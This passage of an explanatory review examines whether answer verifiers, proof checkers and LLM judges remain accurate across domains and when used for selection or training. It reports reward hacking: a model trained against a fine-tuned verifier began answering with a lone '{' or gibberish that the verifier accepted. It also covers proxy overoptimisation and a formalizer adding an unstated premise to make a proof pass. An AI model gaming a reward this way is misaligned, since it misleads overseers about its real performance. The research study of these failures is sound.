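| Biology | 45 | 91 / 12 | 93 / 23 | 86 / 37 |
| Physics | 88 | 93 / 8 | 99 / 14 | 98 / 30 |

Li and colleagues report accuracy and the true-accept rate. The base rates and false-accept rates in the table are calculated from their percentages. With accuracy *A*, true-accept rate *t* and base rate *p*, the false-accept rate is

*f* = 1 − (*A* − *tp*)/(1 − *p*).

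For General-Verifier in mathematics, *A* is 0.688, *t* is 0.881 and *p* is 0.362, so *f* is about 0.42. The biology figures appear to be based on only about 250 answers.

xVerify rarely accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 44% of the correct ones in mathematics. This is surprising, since people usually think of mathematics as the easiest subject to check. One possible reason is that an expert-level answer may be a long expression with many equivalent forms, while a compound in chemistry has only a few names. Its makers' tests had given little warning of a failure this large, even though they included new question sets.

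General-Verifier had the opposite problem, accepting 30% to 42% of wrong answers. Its accuracy was 94% in physics and 69% in mathematics, but this gap overstates how much better it suits physics. Because most of the physics answers were correct, accepting all of them would have given an accuracy of 88%. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to General-Verifier, which learned to compare short extracted answers but here received whole responses with a prompt designed for xVerify.

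Li and colleagues conclude that specialised verifiers are accurate but miss correct answers, while general models accept more of them but are less stable. The table mostly fits this description, although in this condition Qwen3-14B was slightly more accurate overall than the best xVerify (91.1% compared with 90.9%). The instability is easier to see in other general models. Qwen2.5-14B was 92% accurate in physics but 62% in biology, and replacing Qwen3-14B with the larger Qwen3-32B lowered accuracy in mathematics from 85% to 75%.

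As a remedy, Li and colleagues suggest filtering answers with a general model first and a specialised one second, which would reduce false acceptances. But because an answer would have to pass both verifiers, a pair that included this xVerify could accept at most 56% of correct mathematics answers.

All four subjects are sciences in which most reference answers are short. The law firm could use this kind of verifier to measure how often the drafting model reaches the right conclusion on past questions its partners have answered. It would first have to test the verifier on legal conclusions, and even then a conclusion that matched the partners' would not show that the model's reasoning was sound. The firm has no reference answers for new questions.

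### Do better-trained models show that the verifier is general?

Developers often support a verifier by showing that models trained with its rewards improve in many subjects. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter verifier on a larger model's judgments of whether responses matched reference answers, without collecting new human labels in each subject. They then used its rewards to train models in fields including medicine, chemistry, psychology, economics and education. These models outperformed much larger open models on questions with free-form answers.

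This shows that comparing answers with references can supply useful rewards well beyond mathematics. It is weaker evidence of the verifier's accuracy in each subject, because a model can improve in a subject for other reasons. When Ma and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on all subjects, its score on MMLU-Pro, the 14-subject exam, rose from 47.7% to 58.9%. Training on mathematics questions alone raised it to 56.9%, so most of the improvement did not require rewards in the other subjects.

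Ma and colleagues also trained the same small model once with General-Verifier and once with a rule-based program. The General-Verifier version scored 2.0 points higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.4 points higher on SuperGPQA, a test covering 285 disciplines. These are small gains given how many correct answers the rule-based program rejects. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) trains a model without a verifier by making the reference answer more probable, and this method matches or beats training with a verifier on several of the same exams.

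As with VersaPRM, showing that a verifier transfers would require testing it on a subject left out of its training data. The test should measure how often the verifier accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. It should also include deliberately bad answers, since some model-based verifiers accept answers with no content.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker applies the same rules to a theorem in algebra and to an argument about a contract. If it accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated premises, whatever the subject. In this sense it is the most general verifier, but someone must first translate the problem into formal language, and the checker cannot verify that the translation is right.

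Suppose a clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for one year after leaving, but the formal version counts the year from the day of signing. The checker may then accept a proof that an employee who left last week is free to join a competitor. The proof is valid only for the formal version, which misstates the clause.

In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) studied systems that use language models for this translation, which is called autoformalization. They count a translation as correct only if the proof checker accepts it and it preserves the meaning of the source. In their system, one model writes a translation, the checker and a second model look for faults, and the first model revises it up to five times.

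On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, the checker accepted 91.4% of the final translations, and 75.6% were both accepted and judged faithful to the source. On e-SNLI, which contains short explanations of everyday inferences, the figures were 99.7% and 63.3%. A user who saw only the checker's verdicts would have thought the system nearly perfect on e-SNLI, where it did worse. The size of the gap is uncertain because a language model judged faithfulness, and on e-SNLI it agreed with human annotators only 70% of the time.

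Revision can itself create the problem. In one e-SNLI case, the system tried to repair a gap in the reasoning by adding the premise that *x* is human, which the source did not state. The judge that compares each formal statement with its source did not flag the addition. Adding a premise is an easy way to make a proof go through, so a lawyer would want to know about every premise added to a client's case.

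That judge's error rates varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Material | Unfaithful statements accepted (%) | Faithful statements rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | Undergraduate mathematics | 73.3 | 0.6 |
| miniF2F | Competition mathematics | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| e-SNLI | Everyday inferences | 24.7 | 6.8 |
| ProntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles | 0.0 | 4.6 |

These rates are rough, because annotators labelled only 25 translations per dataset and just one from ProntoQA contained an unfaithful statement. Still, the judge accepted far more unfaithful statements on ProofNet than on miniF2F, although both are sets of mathematics problems translated for the same proof checker. The proof checker carries over to new domains unchanged, but the judge that checks whether translations preserve meaning has the same problems as any other language-model judge.

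Adding more checks does not always help. Let *w* be the share of problems on which the system returns a wrong translation that passes every check, and *c* the share on which it returns a correct one. Suppose a new check would accept a fraction *m* of those wrong translations and reject a fraction *f* of the correct ones. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the sequence of candidate translations stays the same, the new share of wrong translations returned lies between

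*mw* and *w* + *cf*.

With *w* = 10%, *c* = 60%, *m* = 40% and *f* = 5%, the share could fall as low as 4% or rise as high as 13%. It can rise because the system keeps revising a correct translation that the new check rejects, and a later version may be wrong and still pass. A check that never rejects a correct translation cannot raise the share.

In their experiments, the value of a check depended heavily on the dataset. Removing the check on the chain of reasoning raised the share of wrong translations returned from 9.0% to 30.4% on ProofNet, but only from 10.7% to 13.0% on e-SNLI. On ProofNet, the proof checker reported most of the faults that this check found and the system fixed, and the errors it reports are always real. On e-SNLI, most were reported by a language model that also rejected many correct first drafts.

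### Tests as specifications

A test suite has the same weakness as a formal statement. If a programmer tests a sorting function only by checking that each item in the output is at least as large as the one before, a function that always returns an empty list will pass. A new task also needs new tests.

A language model can write such checks. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) give a model outputs labelled right or wrong and ask it for short Python functions that separate them. A search then repeatedly picks a promising set of functions, shows the model examples that the set misjudged, and asks for improved versions. The final sets contain one to six functions.

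Pezeshkpour and Hruschka built these sets from GPT-4.1 outputs, then applied them unchanged to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite outputs on the same benchmarks. The table gives F1 scores for functions written by two models.

| Benchmark | Written by GPT-5.4: GPT-4.1 outputs | Written by GPT-5.4: Gemini outputs | Written by Gemini 3.1 Pro: GPT-4.1 outputs | Written by Gemini 3.1 Pro: Gemini outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
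| AIME (mathematics) | 80.1 | 74.8 | 62.5 | 77.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 79.6 | 78.7 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling software tools) | 85.1 | 49.7 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 42.6 | 37.1 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

Most of the sets kept much of their accuracy when a different model wrote the outputs, while length, for example, did not always remain accurate as a signal. The clearest failure was on ComplexFuncBench, where GPT-5.4's functions fell from 85.1 to 49.7. That appears to be the score for rejecting every output, which would make the functions useless there. The scores on GPT-4.1 outputs are somewhat inflated because the search chose the functions that did best on those same outputs.

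This is transfer between models, not between tasks, because each benchmark had its own functions. The most common kind checked the output's format or structure. A function that requires a whole number from 0 to 999 would suit AIME, whose answers all take that form, but would reject every legal memo.

The firm could write some checks once and use them on any memo, whether it covers employment, tax or property law. A program could confirm that each cited case appears in a legal database and that each quotation matches the judgment. But a memo could pass both checks and still draw the wrong conclusion from real cases.

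## Can a language model prompted as a judge verify work in any domain?

A program can confirm that a cited case exists, but someone has to read the case to tell whether it supports the memo's conclusion. A language model could do this reading. The firm would describe a good memo in a prompt, add a draft and ask for a score. The firm could start without labelled memos, and a hospital could use the same model to judge discharge notes by changing the prompt.

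The argument that a language model prompted as a judge can verify work in any domain rests on its general capability. Leading models are trained on text about law, medicine and most other subjects, so they start with knowledge that a scorer trained on mathematics lacks. Newer models also do better, at least on some tasks, such as finding the invalid steps in Chi and Wang's logic problems. Comparisons with human experts are more mixed. Judges predicted experts' ratings fairly well in a counselling programme that supplied no training data, but most did no better than guessing when asked which research proposals experts preferred.

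### A finer score from the same model

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok and colleagues improve a judge without training it. Their score averages the possible scores *s*, weighted by the model's probabilities *p*(*s*):

expected score = Σ *s* × *p*(*s*).

Suppose a judge rates memos from 1 to 5. For one memo, it gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5. For another, it gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 3. A judge that reports only its most likely score would give both memos a 4, but their expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6, so the expected score ranks the first memo higher.

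The method also runs the judge several times and averages the results. This removes random variation but not a consistent mistake. If each run has a fixed bias *b* and independent noise with variance σ², the average of *K* runs has an expected squared error of

*b*² + σ²/*K*.

With a bias of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error falls from 1.25 for one run to about 0.31 for the average of sixteen, but no number of runs can bring it below 0.25. A judge model that wrongly treats a precedent as still good law will tend to make the same mistake on every run.

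The last part of the method splits the judgment into separate criteria. For a memo, the judge might answer one question about whether it states the rule correctly and another about whether it deals with the cases against the client. This could reduce bias as well as noise, because good prose has less influence on the answer to a narrow question.

Kwok and colleagues report that repeating the evaluation and splitting the criteria both consistently improved accuracy. The whole system scored 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, and 78.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software. It scored 87.4% on RoboRewardBench, a test of judging robots' behaviour, and 73.3% on MedAgentBench, where agents carry out tasks in a simulated medical-records system. All four scores were the best at the time.

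When a verifier chooses among an agent's attempts, the final score depends on both the agent and the verifier. Suppose a system solves 78% of tasks, and a perfect verifier would have raised that to 85%, the share of all tasks with at least one correct attempt. If choosing attempts at random would have solved 70%, the verifier added 8 of a possible 15 points. If random choice would have solved 77%, it added only 1 of a possible 8. A high score in medicine therefore shows that the agent and judge together do well on those tasks, but doesn't establish that the judge is good at medicine.

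### Three counselling programmes

*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) tested LLM judges against experts in counseling, a domain with no answer key. The study used 195 recorded training conversations in which a student counsels an actor or a fellow student playing a role. Experts had given each student an overall mark on a scale of up to five points.

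| | Tick bites | Vaccination | School problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 57 | 53 | 85 |
| Person assessed | Medical student | Medical student | Student teacher |
| Person counselled | Patient | Parent of an infant | Parent of a pupil |
| Experts' instrument | Berlin Global Rating | Berlin Global Rating | Teacher questionnaire |
| Number of expert raters | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The system first has four small language-model judges read the transcript and rate specific qualities, such as how well the student paraphrases the other person's concerns. The judges never see an expert's mark. A regression then combines their ratings with some measurements of voice, gaze and facial expression to predict the overall mark. The researchers fitted this regression on experts' marks from two of the programmes and tested it on the third.

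The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.533 with the experts' marks. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, this corresponds to putting about 69 of every 100 pairs of students in the right order. A regression fitted on other sessions from the same programme did worse, with a correlation of 0.420, or about 64 pairs in 100. The outside programmes supplied more training sessions, but predictions based on them were still better when the researchers made the amounts equal. This may be because a regression fitted on a single small programme reflects the habits of that programme's few raters.

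The judges' ratings alone reached 0.523, so almost all of the useful information was in the transcripts. The questions the judges were asked also mattered. For one judge, replacing general qualities such as clarity and engagement with qualities from the experts' own instruments raised the correlation from about 0.32 to 0.42. However, the wording that experts had validated for human raters was evidently not the best wording for a model. On 30 pilot sessions, the instruments' original questions about overall quality had correlations of 0.26 to 0.28, compared with 0.35 for a rephrased version.

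The three programmes were all at one German university, and each used simulated conversations to assess a student in the counselling role. Their instruments came from different theories of counselling but covered many of the same techniques, including active listening and offering support. The two medical programmes shared an instrument and one rater. The teacher programme had its own instrument and raters, yet the predictions were most accurate there. For the law firm, the closest comparison would be moving from employment memos to tax memos, not from mathematics to law.

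This is good evidence of transfer, though the test programme may have slightly influenced the prompts, because the researchers chose the wording of the judges' questions partly by comparing the answers with experts' marks on pilot sessions. The experts' marks were also noisy, which limits how well any judge could do. When two experts rated the same vaccination or school session, they gave exactly the same mark less than half the time.

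### Which research proposal is better?

Judges did much worse in a test of research judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. They started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote new proposals in response. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 of the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

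Reliable labels were hard to get. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, among researchers who said they were strongly confident, the figure was 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time.

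A perfect judge would not score 100% on this test, because some labels are probably wrong. Suppose every researcher identifies the better proposal with the same probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.77,

which gives a *q* of about 0.87. A judge that always recognised the better proposal would then match about 87% of the labels. The same calculation for the 53% agreement before discussion gives a *q* of only 0.62.

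The models' scores ranged from about 41% to 60%. Claude Fable 5 did best, and the other 18 models all scored within the range expected from guessing. Even the 60% could be luck, because each model's margin of error is about ten points and the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. But it is hard to explain as luck that Fable 5 also improved on both tasks when it reasoned for longer, from 48% to 60% when comparing two proposals and from 46% to 58% when scoring them one at a time.

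Some of the failures come from sensitivity to the order of the proposals. Swapping two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Even when Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders to correct for this bias, most models still scored near chance.

The judges also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although their instructions, like the researchers', told them not to focus on this. The question seemed to drive 42% of the models' explanations for pairs that answered the same question, compared with 5% for other pairs. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same test conditions, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question, which is worse than chance. Removing the question from the prompt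 raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

The way the researchers filtered the proposals may also have made the test unusually hard for models. Opus 4.6 had already graded the proposals several times, and only the ones it preferred went forward, so those with faults a model could easily see had probably been removed before any human read them. The models might do better on an unfiltered set. However, a firm that uses one model to write and sort drafts and another to choose among the remaining drafts would face much the same difficulty.

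A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the commenter notes that Fable 5 wrote little and apparently could not search the web. More time might improve both the labels and the models' choices, so it is hard to predict how the gap would change.

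### Do stronger models make better judges?

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored near chance on *TASTE*. If judging simply improved with general capability, they should have clearly outscored the other models. The test is too small to rule out a modest improvement with capability, since models scoring 48% and 58% might be equally good. But it does show that a model can be excellent at carrying out tasks and still be poor at predicting the research that experts would choose.

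Unlike the proposals in *TASTE*, the deductions in the logic problems on which newer models improved so much can be checked using only what is on the page. Baig and colleagues analysed transcripts of the researchers' discussions to find the sources of disagreement. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one of them did not know about relevant earlier work.

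A more capable model should make fewer reading errors and draw on more of the earlier work, and it might predict experimental results better. But it would still have to learn from these particular researchers how much weight they give to novelty. Examples of their preferences did not reliably teach this, since they helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. The models' explanations suggested that they often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

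The counselling judges had an easier task in this respect. They rated qualities visible in the transcript, and a regression fitted on more than a hundred experts' marks set the weight of each quality. The *TASTE* judges had to predict the value of work that nobody had done yet and weigh the considerations themselves.

### Judges trained for the job

A developer can also fine-tune a judge on labelled comparisons. Fine-tuned judges are often smaller and cheaper than prompted ones of similar accuracy, and less prone to common biases such as favouring long answers. However, they depend on their training examples. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how they perform when the questions or the models writing the answers change.

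The researchers used competition mathematics and MMLU-Pro, a 14-subject exam. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so the judge could not succeed by recognising the better model. They sorted the models that wrote the answers into a weaker, mostly older group, which got 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems right on one attempt, and a stronger group, which got 42% to 50% right. They then fine-tuned three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using three methods for each.

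In mathematics, all nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop could be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. But when Singh and colleagues trained new judges on the stronger models' answers, these did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on such answers than the old judges had, so outdated training examples were at least part of the problem. Judges transferred better in the other direction. On the weaker models' answers, the new judges ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than judges trained on those answers.

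Every judge also did worse on questions it had not seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions, probably because the judges had partly learned the answers to their training questions, which helps only when those questions come up again. The unseen questions came from the same two datasets, so performance dropped even without a change of domain. If the law firm fine-tuned a judge on last year's memos, the firm would need to test the judge on new legal questions, and again whenever it changed the model that writes the drafts.

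Prompted judges have no task-specific training examples to go out of date, which is an advantage for general use. Their prompts can still go out of date, because instructions adjusted to catch one model's typical mistakes may miss those of its successor.

### Skill at a task and validity as its judge

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues question the assumption that models are good evaluators because they are good at many other tasks. An evaluator has to apply someone else's standard, but the paper cites research finding that LLM judges often use their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and that they confuse separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. Even a model that can pass the bar exam could give an answer a higher score for legal accuracy when only the prose has improved, a failure of what measurement theorists call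 discriminant validity.

A model can answer most questions in a domain correctly and still fail to catch wrong answers. For example, a model might answer 80% of legal questions correctly and judge an answer by checking whether it matches its own. If it also wrote the answers it is judging, and always answers a given question the same way, its false-accept rate will be 100%, because it will approve every answer, including the 20% that are wrong.

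Chehbouni and colleagues use SummEval, a standard set of human-rated summaries, to illustrate their doubts about correlation with human ratings. The human raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, following a written definition. Later studies that used these ratings to validate LLM judges gave the judges different instructions. One used its own definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3, and another asked which of two summaries was more fluent without defining the word. When a judge's scores correlate with the human ratings under these conditions, it is unclear what the two sets of scores have in common. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite a finding that correlations can look artificially high when the human raters are themselves uncertain.

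These objections are better treated as reasons to test a judge than as reasons to expect it to fail. We can compare its verdicts with experts' in the domain where it will be used without settling what the model understands. Human experts might not pass such a test either. The safety researchers were skilled at their work, but their first preferences agreed only 53% of the time. In *PRBench*, by contrast, most of the judges did well once experts had written the criteria.

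The counselling study also gives some evidence that judges' scores depend on the criteria they are given. If the scores reflected only a general impression, asking about the experts' own criteria should not have raised the correlation by almost a third. However, the experts' set had eight questions and the general set had five, so the number of questions may account for some of the gain. The study also did not show that a judge's score for, say, paraphrasing measures only paraphrasing, because the regression could use any score that helped to predict the overall mark. A more direct check is to change one quality in a text and see which scores change.

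The reply works only if experts can supply labels worth matching, and selecting such labels tends to exclude the hardest cases. Baig and colleagues raised agreement from 53% to 77% largely by keeping pairs in which a confident researcher saw a clear difference. A judge that matched the researchers on those pairs would deserve some trust on clear choices. But the law firm's partners may need help mainly with memos they disagree on, and a test built the same way would contain few of those.

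## Is a proxy that grades well also safe to select answers with or train on?

Suppose the law firm tests a judge on its own memos and finds that it passes only 2% of the wrong ones, a good result for a grader. The firm then has a model write 64 drafts of each memo and files one that the judge accepts. The subject, the drafting model and the judge are the same as in the test, but the result no longer applies to the memos the firm files. The test measured how often the judge passes a typical wrong memo, whereas the filed memos were selected because the judge passed them and can include wrong ones that it overrates.

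Moving a proxy from grading to selection or training is therefore a second kind of transfer, and it can fail even when the domain stays the same.

### Sixty-four wrong drafts

If all 64 drafts are wrong and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one draft passes is

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%.

Real errors tend to cluster, which can greatly change this figure. Suppose the judge accepts a fifth of the wrong drafts on 10% of questions and none on the rest. Its average false-accept rate is still 2%, but it accepts at least one wrong draft on only about 10% of questions. If the 64 drafts are near-copies that it accepts or rejects together, the figure is 2%. You can't distinguish these cases using a validation set with one answer per question.

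Errors can also cluster across judges, which makes a second opinion less useful. A second judge with the same 2% rate and independent errors would cut the 73% to 2.5%, but one that made exactly the same mistakes would leave it at 73%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* measured this overlap with eight LLM judges and 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six judges, compared with the roughly 15% expected if the judges' errors were independent.

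Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges barely changed selection accuracy on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers and 4.8 points with 64. Choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many weaker verifiers beat the judges on MATH-500, with 86% to 93% accuracy compared with about 81%, but did worse than a single judge call on GPQA, at about 43%.

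### When more attempts stop helping

Usually some of the drafts are correct. For one question, let *p* be the chance that a draft is correct, *t* the true-accept rate and *f* the false-accept rate. If the system picks at random among the accepted drafts, its chance of returning a correct one from *N* drafts is

precision × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ], where *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Here *s* is the chance that the judge accepts any one draft. As *N* grows, the term in brackets approaches 1, so the chance of success rises toward the precision but never exceeds it. If one draft in a hundred is correct, a judge with a true-accept rate of 90% and a false-accept rate of 2% has a precision of only 31%. A thousand drafts would almost certainly include a correct one, but the system would still return a wrong one more than two-thirds of the time.

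Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, conclude that no number of attempts lets a weak model match a sufficiently strong one when the verifier is imperfect. When they accounted for the harm from wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found that the benefit of better dividing a fixed number of attempts among many problems almost disappeared at a false-accept rate of 5%. Most of the learned reward models tested on hard problems barely separated right answers from wrong ones. False acceptances do the most damage on hard problems, where people have the most reason to draw many attempts.

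### Reward-model overoptimisation

Much of what researchers know about optimising against a proxy comes from reward models that predict human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxies on its preferences, then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, using either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning. As the optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, it followed

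*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Proxies trained on more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers moving outside the range on which the proxy was trained. For example, longer answers may be better within that range but not beyond it. Strong optimisation can thus change the domain even if the questions stay the same. Random error alone would not explain the fall. If a proxy's score were true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, choosing higher-scoring answers would improve quality less than the scores suggested, but it would never make answers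 worse.

Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

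√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the divergence allowed. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. They tested the dependence on *M* with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, choosing among up to 8,192 responses, and the formula fitted well. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √log *M* grows by a factor of only 1.4.

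In the full theory, only comparisons relevant to a new prompt count. Few comparisons between mathematics solutions would be relevant to a legal memo, so even a proxy trained on many of them should support little optimisation of legal memos. This is an inference from the theory, as the experiments varied the amount of data but not the subject.

### Better graders, worse teachers

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor guide to how well it works in training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), leading reward models with higher scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, tended to give worse results in training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists nine strong reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on its own accuracy test. Their accuracy gave almost no guidance about training, since the language models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and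 the best result came from the reward model with the second-lowest accuracy. Accuracy was somewhat more useful for predicting how well they selected answers. Best-of-N results ranged from 48.0 to 53.8, and the least accurate reward model did worst.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on how far apart they are. A scorer that gave every correct memo 0.501 and every wrong one 0.500 would have an AUROC of 1.0 and select perfectly. But training on those raw scores would be very slow, because correct and wrong memos would get almost the same reward. The spread also depends on which answers a model tends to write, so the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another.

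Training can also quickly move a model in the wrong direction. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with reference answers. A rule-based program checked each answer, and a small language model rechecked those the program rejected. When the second checker was an off-the-shelf model, the trained model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% when only the program checked answers.

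Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model as a verifier. On a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training steps, the model being trained with this verifier had begun to answer with a single "{" or gibberish, which the verifier often accepted. The reward jumped while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell, and benchmark accuracy peaked at 55.6%. The same kind of exploitation occurred in training on general science questions.

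A version of xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted empty symbols and gibberish in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with 29.5% and 10.6% respectively for the fine-tuned verifier. Its rewards also stayed close to GPT-4o's judgments throughout training. However, a larger version rejected 44% of correct mathematics answers in Li and colleagues' tests. Such a verifier would badly underestimate a model's accuracy, but it might still be a safer training signal than a more lenient one, because accepting gibberish teaches the model to produce more of it, while rejecting a correct answer wastes an example.

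### The same recipe on two exams

A verifier that works as a training signal in one domain can fail in another. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, used two Gemini models as verifiers to train smaller models that answer questions about images. Each smaller model generated four answers to each question, and Gemini scored them without access to the correct answer. Training then used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair, making the first more likely and the second less likely.

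Lin tried this on MathVista, a set of math problems with images, and on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, covering 30 subjects. The MMMU tests used six combinations of model and verifier. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Test | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista, one combination | +9.6 | +8.0 |
| MMMU, same combination | +3.8 | −0.8 |
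| MMMU, average of six | +3.52 | −1.42 |
| MMMU, average of six, with filtered pairs | +5.87 | +0.98 |
| MMMU, average of six, with pairs ordered by the answer key | +6.67 | +0.80 |

On MMMU, unfiltered training improved held-out accuracy in only two of the six combinations. A developer who checked only the questions used in training would have seen an improvement on both exams. That improvement would have been misleading, even though the model never saw the correct answers, because the model had practised on those questions and what it learned did not carry over to others.

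The verifier was only part of the cause. Held-out accuracy rose by only 0.80 points even when Lin used the answer key to order the pairs, so a perfect verifier would not have achieved much more.

To separate the two causes, Lin used two angles to compare the directions in which training would move the model's parameters. The first is between the direction from the verifier's pairs and the direction from correctly ordered pairs on the same questions. The second is between that correct direction and the direction from correctly ordered pairs on held-out questions. If the two angles add up to less than 90°, a small training step must help on the held-out questions, at least by the measure used in training.

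For MathVista, the angles were about 41° and 39°. For one MMMU combination, they were 68° and 72°, which are too large to determine the outcome. In that case, the verifier's direction was about 97° from the held-out one, so training moved the model slightly the wrong way. This comparison, like the one between probe directions, requires labels from the new domain.

Lin's remedy is to keep a pair only if the verifier scored the preferred answer at least 0.9. A large gap between the two scores is not enough, because if all four answers are wrong, the highest score might be 0.5 and the lowest 0.1, and training would reinforce a wrong answer. In one combination, the filter raised the share of preferred answers that were correct from 41% to 64%, and cut the share of pairs in which a wrong answer was preferred to a correct one from 12.0% to 4.6%. Filtered training beat unfiltered training on held-out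 questions in all six combinations. However, the filter can work in a new domain only if the verifier still tends to score correct answers higher there.

The size of the harm is uncertain because most of the results come from single runs and the held-out MMMU set had only 200 questions, so a drop of 1.42 points is about three questions. The contrast between training questions and new ones is better supported because it also appeared on ScienceQA, where unfiltered training raised scores by 5.1 points on the training questions and lowered them by 1.2 on 300 others.

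### Arithmetic checks beyond arithmetic

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) reports a more successful case. A four-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each GSM8K word problem in the training set. A program kept the solutions that had the correct final answer and passed three checks on their reasoning. It recalculated the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed without explanation, and rejected impossible values such as a negative number of people. About a third of the solutions with correct answers failed these checks. Zhang trained the model on those that passed and repeated the process for five rounds.

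Accuracy on new GSM8K problems rose from 80.5% to 91.0%, compared with 85.8% when the program checked only final answers. On MATH-500, which supplied no training data, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 51.2%. Checking only final answers gave 46.2%, and keeping solutions that agreed with the majority gave 48.0%. Zhang reports larger gains in algebra and number theory than in geometry and combinatorics, where there is less arithmetic to check, but gives no separate figures.

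The model's skill transferred to harder mathematics, but the program never graded a MATH-500 solution, so the result does not show that the program's checks are accurate on those problems. The checks would be little use on legal memos, because the arithmetic check passes any solution in which it finds no calculations. Zhang expects each new domain to need its own checker, and does not claim that the method generalises automatically.

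### The evidence each use requires

To measure a model's accuracy, the firm needs partners' verdicts on a random sample of the model's memos. The sample must include enough correct and wrong memos to estimate how often the judge accepts each kind. The firm can then use those two rates to correct the judge's count.

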